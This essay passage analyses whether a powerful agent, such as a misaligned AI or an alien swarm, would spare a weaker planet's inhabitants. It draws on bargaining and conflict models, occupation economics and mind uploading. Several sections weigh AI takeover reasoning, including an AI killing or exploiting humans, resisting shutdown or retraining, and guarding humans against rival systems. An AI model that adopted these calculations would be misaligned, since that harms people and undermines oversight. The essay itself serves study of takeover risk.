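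Commenters replied that ants would need more than the ability to communicate. To clean a cafeteria, they would also have to plan the work, recognize when the floor was clean enough, and find the bin if somebody had moved it. An employer that had to do all of that for them might find it easier to do the cleaning too. Humans can plan and check their own work by human standards, but a much more capable agent might find those standards as inadequate as we would find an ant's.

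Another commenter pointed out that plenty of animals can communicate with us and get very little for it. The trainer of Lassie, the film dog, may earn millions, but Lassie gets a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears. If a dog won't cooperate, breeders produce one that will. Humans drove the Syrian wild ass extinct after finding a better animal to ride. Keeping a research chimpanzee can cost more than $20,000 a year, and the commenter doubted that a chimpanzee could sell any service worth that much, especially since it might attack people.

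As others replied, pet owners spend a lot on their animals' welfare, but mostly because they are fond of them. Dogs probably had a better bargain when they first joined human camps and humans needed them more. If the stronger side's power is still growing, the weaker side's bargain may get worse in the same way.

Grace concedes much of this. Ants can do things that we can't, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans can at some point. Humans will then be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if they could talk. She argues only that AI may become powerful before it can do everything humans can, so people may keep some niche uses for a while. That seems right for an AI that develops among humans, but the argument is much weaker for a visitor that can already enclose a star when it reaches an inhabited planet.

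### Mosquitoes

A later version of the argument, from a debate about comparative advantage, replaces the ants with mosquitoes. Suppose we could offer mosquitoes a steady supply of stored blood, which for most mosquito species could come from cattle or pigs, in return for never biting people again. Both sides would gain. The commenter who proposed this said the obstacle is coordination rather than power, because mosquitoes can't make agreements. Wiping them out would be very difficult and would damage the environment, so a rational humanity would prefer the trade even if it didn't value mosquitoes at all.

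When told that technology will make extermination cheap, the commenter answered that it should make blood cheaper too. Anyone who expects extermination to become the better option therefore has to explain why its price will fall faster than the price of blood.

But an agent has to kill the mosquitoes only once, while it has to keep supplying the blood. If extermination costs E and the blood costs b per year, paying for T years is cheaper only when

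bT < E.

If exterminating other creatures takes as many resources as giving them blood for 1,000 years, a patient agent with a billion years ahead of it exterminates them. The choice would be the same if both amounts fell by the same proportion. Continuing to give blood would be better only if extermination caused lasting damage of its own, or if the amount of blood were tiny enough.

The mosquitoes are also selling something unusual, an end to the harm they do. The planet's inhabitants can sell that only if they can harm the agent, so this version of the argument depends on their power to do so rather than on what they can produce. The example refutes the general claim that the strong never trade with the weak, which is all the commenter wanted it to do, but it gives little reason to expect a trade at the star.

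### Bandits who stay

The agent could force people to hand over what they produce instead of paying them for work. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) explained why a ruler who doesn't care about his subjects may still leave them enough to live on. He contrasted *roving bandits*, who take everything and move on, with a *stationary bandit*, who settles down, keeps other thieves out and taxes the same people every year. In 1920s China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily but also fought off a roving bandit called White Wolf, and most people there apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

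A stationary bandit takes only part of what people produce, because they would stop working if he took it all. Suppose a village produces 120 sacks of grain a year without taxes, and 120 × (1 − t) sacks when the bandit takes a share t.

| Tax rate | Harvest | Ruler's tribute | Left to the villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 25% | 90 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 75% | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
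| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler collects the most at a rate of 50%. If the villagers need 20 sacks to live, they survive, even though he never considered their welfare. If they need 40, he has to lower the rate to about 42% to get a harvest next year, but he still collects 29.3 sacks. He also has a reason to invest in the village. At a rate of 50%, he gains from digging irrigation ditches if each sack he spends adds more than two sacks to the harvest.

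Whether a ruler gains more from collecting tribute than from seizing everything depends on how long he expects to stay. Suppose the village's seed, animals and tools are worth 100 sacks, and a year's tribute is 30. A ruler who expects to be gone in a year will seize them, because the tribute would exceed their value only after three years and four months. Olson concluded that a ruler with no reason to care about future output becomes a roving bandit again.

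The ruler must also have no better use for the land. If machines could farm it and bring him 35 sacks a year after upkeep, he would clear the village, because the most its people can give him is 30. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle, unlike a wolf. The comparison is good, but ranchers also send cattle to slaughter, and they sell the herd if growing wheat on the land would earn more.

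Tribute therefore has to meet the same upkeep condition as trade. Olson thinks hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own food to justify guarding him. Farming raised what a captive could produce, and conquest became worthwhile.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximizer, and offers Stalin and Mao as examples of real stationary bandits. This objection is a serious problem for a theory of dictatorship, but it matters less for a rational agent at a star, which will correctly calculate whether to keep the inhabitants. That agent might still find that removing them is more productive than keeping them.

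### What occupiers have collected

Olson's farmers produced grain, but many people have thought modern economies are much harder to exploit. On this view, an occupier faces a nationalist population and a complicated economy that only works if people cooperate, so occupation costs more than it brings in. *Does Conquest Pay?*, by the political scientist Peter Liberman (1996), tested this against the German occupations of both world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

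Liberman found that ruthless occupiers could exploit industrial societies very effectively by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate. Industrial development helped occupiers by giving them more ways to apply pressure and the occupied population more reasons to cooperate. Occupations paid badly when the occupier was unwilling to be brutal, put strategic aims ahead of profit, had too little time, or held a country with little industry. Liberman estimated that a conquered country was worth about half as much economically as a committed ally, and he considered this estimate conservative.

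Later figures from Nazi-occupied Europe support him. Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. By 1943, half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort. Money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. Clandestine production made up 20 to 25% of Dutch farm output, but this didn't greatly impede the occupiers.

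The people who paid for this survived, but lived poorly. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* estimates that the French payments to Germany required a 16% cut in consumption for twenty years. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, Germany took so much food that French adults had to live on 1,500 calories a day.

Critics have questioned how much the profits prove. In *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a review of the book for Times Higher Education, Alex Danchev argued that Liberman defined profitability too narrowly, because Germany's conquests also provoked the coalitions that destroyed it. Liberman himself acknowledged these consequences. In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) argued that conquering the most advanced economies had become much less rewarding because companies had spread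 production across many countries.

A larger problem for our purposes is that all of these occupiers needed workers. Germany could seize a French factory, but it needed French machinists to run it because its own men were at the front. The occupied people's work was valuable because the occupiers had no cheap substitute for it. Liberman's evidence shows that a conqueror without such a substitute can make P − D large, but not what a conqueror with one would do.

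The Wilson Quarterly notes that in the same war Germany exploited the conquered Slavic countries more ruthlessly than it exploited France, and that Hitler's plan marked them for eradication. This is only a hint about the economics, because racial ideology drove the plan. Still, Germany treated people far worse where it didn't intend to keep them, even though it was short of labor.

An alien agent that arrives with self-copying machines already has replacements for the local workers. An AI that starts out on the inhabited planet might need human miners, technicians and factory workers until it has enough robots. During that period it would be a stationary bandit, but one that expects to stop needing its subjects. By Olson's reasoning, it would stop investing in them well before it could do without them. If it expected robots to replace human workers in ten years, it would have no economic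 reason to feed a newborn child, who would take nearly twenty years to become a worker.

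## The costs of taking by force, and when a settlement fails

People whose work isn't worth their upkeep may still keep something if the agent would lose enough by taking it by force. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out how much they could hope to keep, though he was writing about states. States know that war brings losses and fight anyway, which is puzzling if they are rational, because they could agree on the likely result in advance and avoid those losses.

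### The bargaining range

Suppose the agent and the planet's inhabitants are dividing something worth 1 in total. If they fight, the agent takes all of it with probability p, and the inhabitants keep all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs the agent a and the inhabitants b. The agent therefore expects p − a from a war and won't settle for a smaller share. The inhabitants expect 1 − p − b, so they will let the agent have any share up to p + b. Both sides prefer a settlement to a war if the agent's share x satisfies

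p − a < x < p + b.

The *bargaining range* is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. It exists whenever fighting would destroy or use up things the two sides value, provided neither side likes gambling for its own sake and the thing at stake can be split finely enough.

If p = 0.9, a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the agent's share lies between 80% and 95%, and the inhabitants keep between 5% and 20%. If the agent can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they get close to 5%. If instead p = 0.9999 and a = 0.0001, the agent won't accept less than 99.98%, so the inhabitants keep at most 0.02%.

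In general, the most the weaker side can keep is (1 − p) + a, where 1 − p is its chance of winning and a is the loss it can inflict on the stronger side. If it can't inflict any loss, it can keep no more than its chance of winning. The inhabitants' own losses, b, don't raise this limit, however terrible they are. They only make the inhabitants willing to accept less.

A share of 0.0002 can be enough for some people to survive. If the two sides are dividing the planet's sunlight, that share is 34 terawatts, which would feed about 3.4 billion people at the crop efficiency assumed earlier, while the other 4.6 billion would starve.

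Fearon measures costs relative to what each side could win, which helps the planet because the agent has so little to win. Greenblatt estimates that the agent gives up at most about a billionth of its resources by sparing the planet. If that is the prize, a = 0.0001 is only 10⁻¹³ of everything the agent could have, and at Ord's rate it loses that much in five hours of delay. A war that delayed the agent's expansion by a year would raise a to 0.18, so the inhabitants could hold out for about 18% of their planet. If they could delay the expansion by five and a half years, they could keep the whole planet. This works only if the war delays the expansion itself, because an agent that can leave a few machines behind to fight while the rest of it goes on launching probes loses almost nothing.

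### The paradox of power

The chance of winning also depends on how hard each side fights, and the weaker side often has reason to fight harder. The economist Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones because they put a larger share of their resources into conflict. The richer side improves its relative position only if the conflict is decisive enough. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) represents decisiveness as a number that scales how much an advantage in force affects the result.

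A simple model shows why this happens. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. The two sides then split everything they produce in proportion to Fᵐ, where F is what a side put into fighting and m is the decisiveness of the conflict. Suppose the rich side starts with 90 units and the poor side with 10. The rich side produces most of the output to be divided, so the poor side gives up little by producing nothing and puts all 10 units into fighting.

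| Decisiveness | Rich side's best fighting effort | Total output | Poor side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 22 | 68 | 22 (32%) |
| m = 4 | 19 | 71 | 5 (7%) |

At m = 1 the poor side more than doubles what it started with, and at m = 4 it loses half.

The split at the star is much more unequal, since the planet receives one part in 2.2 billion of the light. With m = 1, the model predicts that the inhabitants would end up with 47,000 times the sunlight they started with. This absurd result comes from counting each unit of the planet's effort as equal to a unit of the agent's. If the inhabitants have no weapon that can reach the swarm, they gain nothing by fighting harder. The paradox arises only when the weaker side can do some damage and a big advantage doesn't guarantee total victory.

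Other models of conflict allow one side to give up. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyzes one in which victory depends on the difference between the resources each side deploys, and finds that the outcome is peace, submission, insurgency or war. Submission seems the most likely outcome for a planet that can't resist.

Sheremeta and his co-authors ran an experiment that let people settle a conflict with a random device instead of fighting. Their model predicted that this option would bring peace between roughly equal parties, but that a much stronger party would prefer to fight. In the experiment, the option also reduced conflict between very unequal parties. This offers a little hope, but the subjects were people, and an indifferent agent would presumably fight when it was much stronger, as the model predicts.

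### Why rational parties fight anyway

If there is always a settlement that both sides prefer, something must stop them from reaching it. Fearon considers three explanations and thinks the last is weak.

**Private information.** Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each $20. If both know the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and both will accept an even split. But if each is sure it would win, each expects $80, and no split satisfies both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by describing the quality of its army, because they had no reason to believe the description, and revealing its plan of attack might have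 ruined the plan.

The agent at the star can easily show how strong it is. It is harder for the inhabitants of a planet to prove that they have a hidden weapon, because they would have the same reason to claim one if they did not. If the agent disbelieves all such claims, inhabitants who do have a weapon may have to use it to prove that it exists.

A **commitment problem** arises when a deal fails because one side can't bind itself to keep it once its power has grown. Here is an example using Fearon's model with made-up numbers. Suppose that humans and an AI divide one unit of resources every year, and that each side values next year's resources at 90% of this year's. The humans have a 50% chance of defeating the AI this year, but only a 10% chance from next year on. The humans would lose 0.5 units by going to war, and the winner would get everything from then on.

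A stream of one unit a year is worth 10 units today. If the humans fight now, they expect half of that, minus the cost of the war, which comes to 4.5. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most this year's entire unit. After that it will be strong enough to leave them only 0.05 a year, just enough to stop them from fighting, and those later payments are worth 0.45 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.45, so they attack.

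An equal split every year would be worth 5 to each side, and both would prefer it to the war. The AI can promise it, but next year it will have no reason to keep the promise. In symbols, if p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the value of next year's resources relative to this year's, the other side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)².

In this example, neither side misunderstands the other, and the humans know exactly how strong the AI is and what it wants. They have reason to fight even if they don't expect it to attack them, because the peace they would have to accept later is so bad.

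At the star, the inhabitants are too weak to strike first, so the same problem takes the form of a treaty that the agent keeps revising. They might get 20% when p = 0.9 and a = 0.1, but only 0.02% once the agent reaches the figures in the second case. The problem also arises when the thing being bargained over would make its owner stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the Winter War followed. If a planet gave the agent its moon, the agent could likewise use the moon to demand more.

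**Indivisible goods.** The two sides may be fighting over something they can't split, such as a throne. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because the parties can nearly always pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia dons, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Starlight and rock are easy to divide, although a share too small to live on is worth little to its recipients.

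Fast-rising power worsens the commitment problem by widening the gap between p₁ and p₂. It probably worsens the private information problem too, since what each side knows about the other goes out of date sooner. It doesn't make goods harder to divide, but a settlement that keeps shrinking may eventually fall below subsistence.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war depends partly on chance.

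### Fear and first strikes

Two civilizations might also attack each other out of fear, even if neither much wants the other's territory. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who trusts the other and is killed can't retaliate.

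Let p_f be one side's chance of winning if it strikes first and p_s its chance if it strikes second. No division of the goods is safe from a surprise attack when

p_f − p_s > a + b.

If each civilization would win 90% of the time by striking first and 10% of the time by striking second, the gap is 0.8. If war costs each of them 0.2 of the value of what they are dividing, the total cost is 0.4, which is less than the gap, so no peace is stable. If war costs each of them 0.5, the total cost is 1.0, and any division that gives each side between 40% and 60% is stable.

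The distances between stars could make this worse. A weapon that travels at almost the speed of light arrives soon after the light that would warn of it. A civilization that asks a neighbor 50 light-years away about its intentions has to wait a century for the answer, and may not understand it. But a civilization that has spread to many stars is hard to destroy in one attack, and the survivors can strike back. Two such civilizations might also merge instead of fighting, if they could trust each other enough.

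Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve. First-strike advantages are a problem mainly between parties that can destroy each other. An agent has little to fear from a planet that can't hurt it, unless the planet might later become able to.

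### The second superintelligence

This possibility is behind Soares's worry that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he grants that people alone might pose no threat, but he thinks a superintelligence would find it easier to take them apart than to monitor them all while they try to evade it.

A commenter in the same thread replied that an AI could guard every human with several superintelligent police, and that running them wouldn't take much energy compared with what the human's body uses. The police could also look after the human habitat. Even if the police for each person used a kilowatt, ten times as much as the person does, guarding 8 billion people would take 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output.

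To compare the options, let L be what the agent would lose to a successful rival and g the cost of the guards. Let q be the chance that people build such a rival if nobody guards them, and r the chance that they manage it anyway. Leaving them unguarded costs the agent qL on average, while guarding them costs g + rL. It should post guards when

(q − r)L > g.

If q is one in a thousand and the rival would take everything, the expected loss from leaving people unguarded is 10⁻³ of the agent's resources. That is a million times Greenblatt's upper estimate of the share needed to preserve the Earth, so Soares is right that a sensible agent wouldn't simply leave people unguarded.

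With guards, the loss is far smaller. Christiano thought that a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. If we take those figures as upper limits, the guards use 10⁻¹² of the agent's resources. If "serious inconvenience" meant losing everything, the remaining risk would add an expected loss of 10⁻⁹, a thousand times what the guards use. That would double what the agent gives up by sparing the planet, and an agent that barely cared enough to spare it might change its mind. If the agent stood to lose only 1% of its resources, the expected loss would be 10⁻¹¹ and would hardly affect the decision.

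The security motive is therefore weak for an agent that can already enclose a star, because any rival would start from one guarded planet and face an enemy with vastly more resources. But the agent has to keep the guards in place for as long as people live there, and those people aren't free to build what they like. An AI that has only just escaped human control would find it much harder to provide guards. Christiano thought killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win.

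### Salib and Goldstein's game

Humans might also still be able to bargain with a weak AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) examines whether changing the law could stop humans and AI systems from fighting. It considers AI systems of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating humanity but would take a serious risk by trying. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to resist. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

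They model this as a game in which each side can either attack (try to disempower the other permanently) or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI and humans face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

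Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted doesn't reliably prevent conflict. Humans could still put an AI to work for them, with the law guaranteeing it a minimum. If a one-sided attack yields 5,000 and the guarantee moves 1,500 of that from humans to an AI that obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI does better than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, no guarantee satisfies both sides, because transferring more than 1,000 to keep the AI from fighting leaves humans with less than 3,000. The guarantee is also hard to believe, because humans gain whenever they break it.

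Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should instead be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Neither side could enforce a contract not to destroy the other, since no court would be left afterwards. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading computing power for a vaccine. In the model, each completed trade adds 3 to each side's total, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

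| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

This answers Fearon's point about the gunslingers, because each side now gains more from trading than from a surprise attack. But attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so mutual war remains an equilibrium alongside peace. Peace depends on each side expecting the other to trade, and fear could still push both into war.

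The model also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the players are very patient. If each side discounts the next trade by a fraction d, an endless series of trades is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is less than 0.06%. Peace therefore fails if the players discount the future by more than about 20% a year when they trade daily, or by more than 0.06% a year when they trade yearly. More frequent trade makes peace easier to sustain.

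A larger problem is that the model gives a successful attacker 5,000 only once, while trade goes on producing wealth forever. A real winner would keep the loser's land, power stations and computers, and could go on producing with them. If it could make more than 3 units with them in the time a trade takes, trade would never catch up, however patient the players were. This is the upkeep condition again, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people can't meet it. They also say that a sufficiently powerful AI may not need anything from humans or run any risk by attacking them, and the agent at the star is that powerful.

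### The case for a negotiated settlement

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, is more optimistic about AI systems whose goals differ from ours. He argues that rational parties usually settle because both avoid the losses of fighting, and that there is no good reason to expect any of the three causes of war to arise between humans and AI. He still estimates a chance of around 5% that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction if transformative AI arrives this century.

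One critic accepted that a settlement might be likely and asked what humans would get from it. They could get no more than the AI would lose by exterminating them, which is the limit in Fearon's model. The critic thought the AI would lose little, since it could release pathogens, poison the water or destroy the food supply. People would need more than that. The critic estimated that humanity would occupy over 5% of the world's land at the population density of Bangladesh. (The figure is closer to 4%, but farms would need much more.) And an AI would want those resources most at the beginning, when its industry was growing fastest.

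The critic also questioned Barnett's claim about commitment, arguing that an AI that keeps getting stronger can break the agreement more easily each year. That objection seems right to me by Fearon's arithmetic, and it is more serious than the one about price, because even a generous settlement is worth little if it lasts only until the AI is strong enough to break it.

Some people who expect AI systems to settle base their case on the rule of law rather than on promises. They argue that AI systems will want secure property because newer and stronger systems could take theirs. Modern societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be old themselves. If AI systems reason the same way, they may keep honoring human property long after humans can no longer defend it. Skeptics reply that AI systems could agree to protect one another's property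 but not that of humans. Strong groups in history have often respected property among themselves while taking it from weaker groups. The rule-of-law argument also requires several AI systems that are wary of each other, so it gives no protection against a single agent that already controls everything around the star.

The remaining option is to make conquest less rewarding. Barnett's critic mentions, as do Salib and Goldstein, a device that would automatically destroy valuable resources if the AI took over. If it could destroy 30% of what the AI hoped to win, humans could insist on roughly 30% in a settlement. The critic doubted that even all the world's nuclear weapons would be enough against an AI that had spread widely. They would be even less useful at the star. The inhabitants could wreck their factories, farms and computers, but a visitor with its own machines has come for the sunlight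 and the rock, which a nuclear war would leave almost untouched.

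## Absorbing a weaker mind: copying, altering and running it

The sunlight and the rock aren't all that the agent could take from the planet. The inhabitants also know things, and an agent with no use for their labor and no fear of their weapons might still want what is in their heads. It could record their minds, run them, alter them, or keep only what they know. (Joining with an equal is a different matter, because an equal can refuse.)

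To record a mind, the agent scans the brain and stores the result. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a method that many people expect to come first: freeze the brain, slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections in each layer, and load this information into a computer model. The agent can then consult whatever the scan captured, or perhaps sell it. It must spend resources on scanning and storage.

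If the agent runs the record, it has an upload, which can work, answer questions and make copies of itself. Suppose an upload runs on 100 watts, as a human body does, and the agent's swarm turns a third of the light it collects into power. The upload then needs 300 watts of sunlight, while a person fed on crops needs about 10,000. The upload also needs no farmland or air, which removes one of the largest terms in the upkeep condition.

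The agent could also edit an upload, or rewire a living brain, until the mind wanted what the agent wanted. The agent would then have a worker it didn't have to pay or guard. But it would need to know which parts to change, and it might ruin whatever made the mind worth having.

Finally, the agent could copy only the facts and skills it can use and delete everything else. This takes the least storage but the most understanding, because the agent has to find the useful knowledge among everything else in a brain. It may not need the brains at all if it can question people and copy their libraries.

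### Who survives

Chalmers splits the question of survival in two: would an upload be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious, in which case an upload wouldn't be conscious. Chalmers thinks the right causal organization is enough. He imagines tiny devices replacing a brain's neurons one at a time, each behaving exactly as its neuron did. The person acts normally throughout and reports no change. If consciousness is gone by the end, either it vanished when a single neuron was replaced, which is hard to believe, or it faded, and halfway through the person was missing much of their experience without noticing anything wrong. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that consciousness stays. He assumes that a computer can reproduce what a neuron does, and he argues that the alternatives are implausible, not impossible.

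Even a conscious upload might be somebody else. On biological theories of identity, a person survives only as long as the brain or the organism does. On psychological theories, a person survives if memories and other mental states carry over in the right way. On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whatever later thing is most closely related to them, within limits. If the agent destroys the body after scanning it, the four acts come out roughly like this:

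| What the agent does | Biological theory | Psychological theory | Closest-continuer theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the mind but never runs it | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| Runs it as an upload | Dies | Survives, if the upload is conscious | Survives, if there is one conscious upload |
| Alters the upload to serve the agent | Dies | Survives only if enough of the old mind carries over | Survives only if enough of the old mind carries over |
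| Keeps the knowledge and deletes the rest | Dies | Dies | Dies |

The first column changes if the agent rewires a living brain instead. The organism is still alive, so on a biological theory the person survives, however much their wants have changed.

Chalmers also gives an argument against surviving as an upload. In his example, a scan leaves Dave unharmed and a computer runs the copy, DigiDave. Most people would say Dave is the one with the body, who keeps his friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the body lives, why would destroying the body turn him into Dave? A closest-continuer theorist, who thinks a person survives as whatever continues them most closely, can answer that DigiDave becomes the closest continuer once the body is gone. Still, it is odd for anyone's survival to depend on what happened to something else. Chalmers leans toward thinking people survive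 destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it.

Copies make the problem worse. Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You* argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which can have many instances just as a book can have many copies. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as one particular thing, so on this argument they are incompatible with uploading. An agent that found a mind useful would presumably run more than one copy, and would soon create cases that those theories handle badly.

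Greenblatt avoids most of this in his notes for Redwood Research by counting unwanted uploads as deaths, even if people object only to what happens to them after the scan. He also counts a change made without informed consent as a death if the person would think it as bad as death, or if it produces an extremely different person, such as someone rewired to approve of the AI. If the agent uploaded all 8 billion people without asking, and half of them would have accepted it on reflection, Greenblatt would count 4 billion deaths, even though the agent had done the same thing to everyone.

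That is a strange definition of death, but it makes sense for counting deaths. Without it, a forecast of few deaths could include outcomes that people would dread as much as death. But if the agent holds a psychological theory of identity, it may count every upload as a survivor.

### Moravec's cyberspace

Moravec described a future in which nearly every mind is a program, starting with robots spreading through space. As their territory grows, a shrinking share of it is undeveloped frontier. He doesn't derive this, but it follows from geometry if the frontier moves outward at a steady speed through evenly spread matter. The volume settled after t years is then proportional to t³, so the latest year adds about 3/t of the total, which is 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.0003% after a million.

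To keep growing, the robots have to make finer use of what they already hold. Moravec compares this to the shrinking of computer parts and expects it to continue until all activity is useful computation. He calls the result a cyberspace and estimates how much would fit in it. A human brain takes under 10¹⁵ bits. A simulated body and surroundings take about a thousand times as much, so a person needs 10¹⁸ bits and a city of a million needs 10²⁴. If every 100 atoms stored one bit, the 10⁵⁶ atoms he counts in the Solar System would hold 10³⁰ such cities.

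Humans get there in stages. They first operate distant robots through a harness, then connect the robots directly to their nerves, and finally replace failing brain tissue piece by piece until no biology remains. They keep a simulated body because the mind copes badly without one. People in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours.

In this cyberspace, minds pay for memory and computing time by selling discoveries, software, brokerage or art, and those that can't cover their costs shrink and disappear or merge with other ventures. Moravec expects uploaded humans to do badly. He compares them to someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. An uploaded human has to turn abstractions into pictures, seeing another program as an animal or a demon and an account as a pile of coins, and then turn the pictures back into abstractions, which uses computing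 time in both directions. A few humans find a niche making human-flavored art. Others economize by dropping the simulated body and then the parts of the brain that interpret the senses. They then buy replacements for their ways of thinking, until nothing human is left.

Much later, some of the resulting superminds occasionally think about the human past. If they do so in enough detail, the people they remember are alive again inside the thought, though the superminds may embellish what they recall. Moravec expects so many of these replays that he thinks the present moment is almost certainly one of them.

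Some of these steps are much better supported than others. The human disadvantage has a mechanism, and Moravec's figures show how large it could be. An upload that keeps a simulated body and surroundings needs about 1,000 times as much memory as one that doesn't, and it has to pay for all of it. But he asserts without argument that everything ends up as computation, which wouldn't hold for agents that want forests. He also asserts that minds which can't pay disappear, but an upload with savings, or one that somebody was fond of, could survive without earning anything.

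The replays have the least support. Moravec says that minds so powerful would need to spend only an infinitesimal share of their effort on them. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they would want to. In his essay on uploading, Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to reconstruct every person of whom there are records. (His own plan is to write about uploading, in the hope that they will rebuild him to prove him wrong.)

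Moravec's minds also compete with each other, whereas a single agent owns all the computers at the star. The uploads there would face no market pressure, but the agent could make the same comparison itself and give their memory to a more compact program. In Moravec's version, people change themselves. Greenblatt doesn't count it as extinction if humans make an informed choice to become very inhuman. It is less clear whether he should count it as extinction if they make that choice because they will otherwise run out of memory.

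### The price of a record

Moravec's figure for one brain gives a lower bound on the energy needed to record everyone. At 10¹⁵ bits each, 8 billion minds come to 8 × 10²⁴ bits. If the agent has to erase old data to make room for them, the Landauer limit at room temperature sets a minimum of

8 × 10²⁴ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁴ joules,

which is the energy in about a gram and a half of sugar. At 100 atoms per bit, a silicon store for all 8 billion would weigh about 37 kilograms.

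This bound excludes scanning, so the actual energy needed could be far higher. If each scan used a megawatt for a year, scanning everyone would take 2.5 × 10²³ joules, about ten billion billion times the minimum. But the Sun emits that much in less than a millisecond, so scanning would use a negligible share of the energy available to an agent with a swarm.

Time could matter more than energy. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people as uploads would take a trillionth of the agent's resources, about as much as it would lose by delaying its expansion for two days. If finishing the scans delayed expansion for longer than that, the loss would exceed his figure. The agent could avoid most of the delay by freezing the brains and scanning them later.

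So even a faint interest in what people know would justify recording them. But once recorded, the people themselves would lose most of their value as a source of information. The informational part of G, the agent's gain from leaving them as they are, would then include only what the scans missed and what the people would go on to learn or invent.

### What living people would add

This remainder could be worth keeping, according to an open letter asking future AI systems to spare humanity. Chakrabarti (2025) adapted the letter from a 2023 version by James Miller and others, and hopes it will end up in those systems' training data.

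A record goes out of date, because living people keep having ideas. The letter suggests that a few people among billions may produce insights unlike any before, and that human thinking might complement the AI's. This is a reason to keep minds running, but uploads can have ideas too, using about 3% of the sunlight. The agent also doesn't need all 8 billion people to learn how such creatures think, since it would learn far more from the first million than from the last million.

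Ecosystems are harder to replace. If the agent wanted to know how a rainforest would evolve, molecule by molecule, a simulation might use far more energy than the forest does, and the most efficient method would be to leave the forest alone and watch it. The letter similarly points out that humanity is a real example of an evolved intelligent species, which might help an AI understand others it meets. How much this protects anyone depends on how much detail the agent needs. Moravec's 10¹⁸ bits would be far too few to describe a person atom by atom.

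The agent may also not yet know what information it will want. Chakrabarti argues that an AI about to turn planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, and should therefore avoid closing off its options. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. A record already keeps many options open, so keeping the people adds option value only for what the record leaves out. Let q be the chance that the missing part will matter, and W its value if it does, as a share of everything the agent could have. Keeping the people for this reason is worthwhile if qW is greater than the share the agent gives up to keep them. If that share is 10⁻⁹ and q is one in a thousand, W has to be more than a millionth, which is about 20,000 galaxies.

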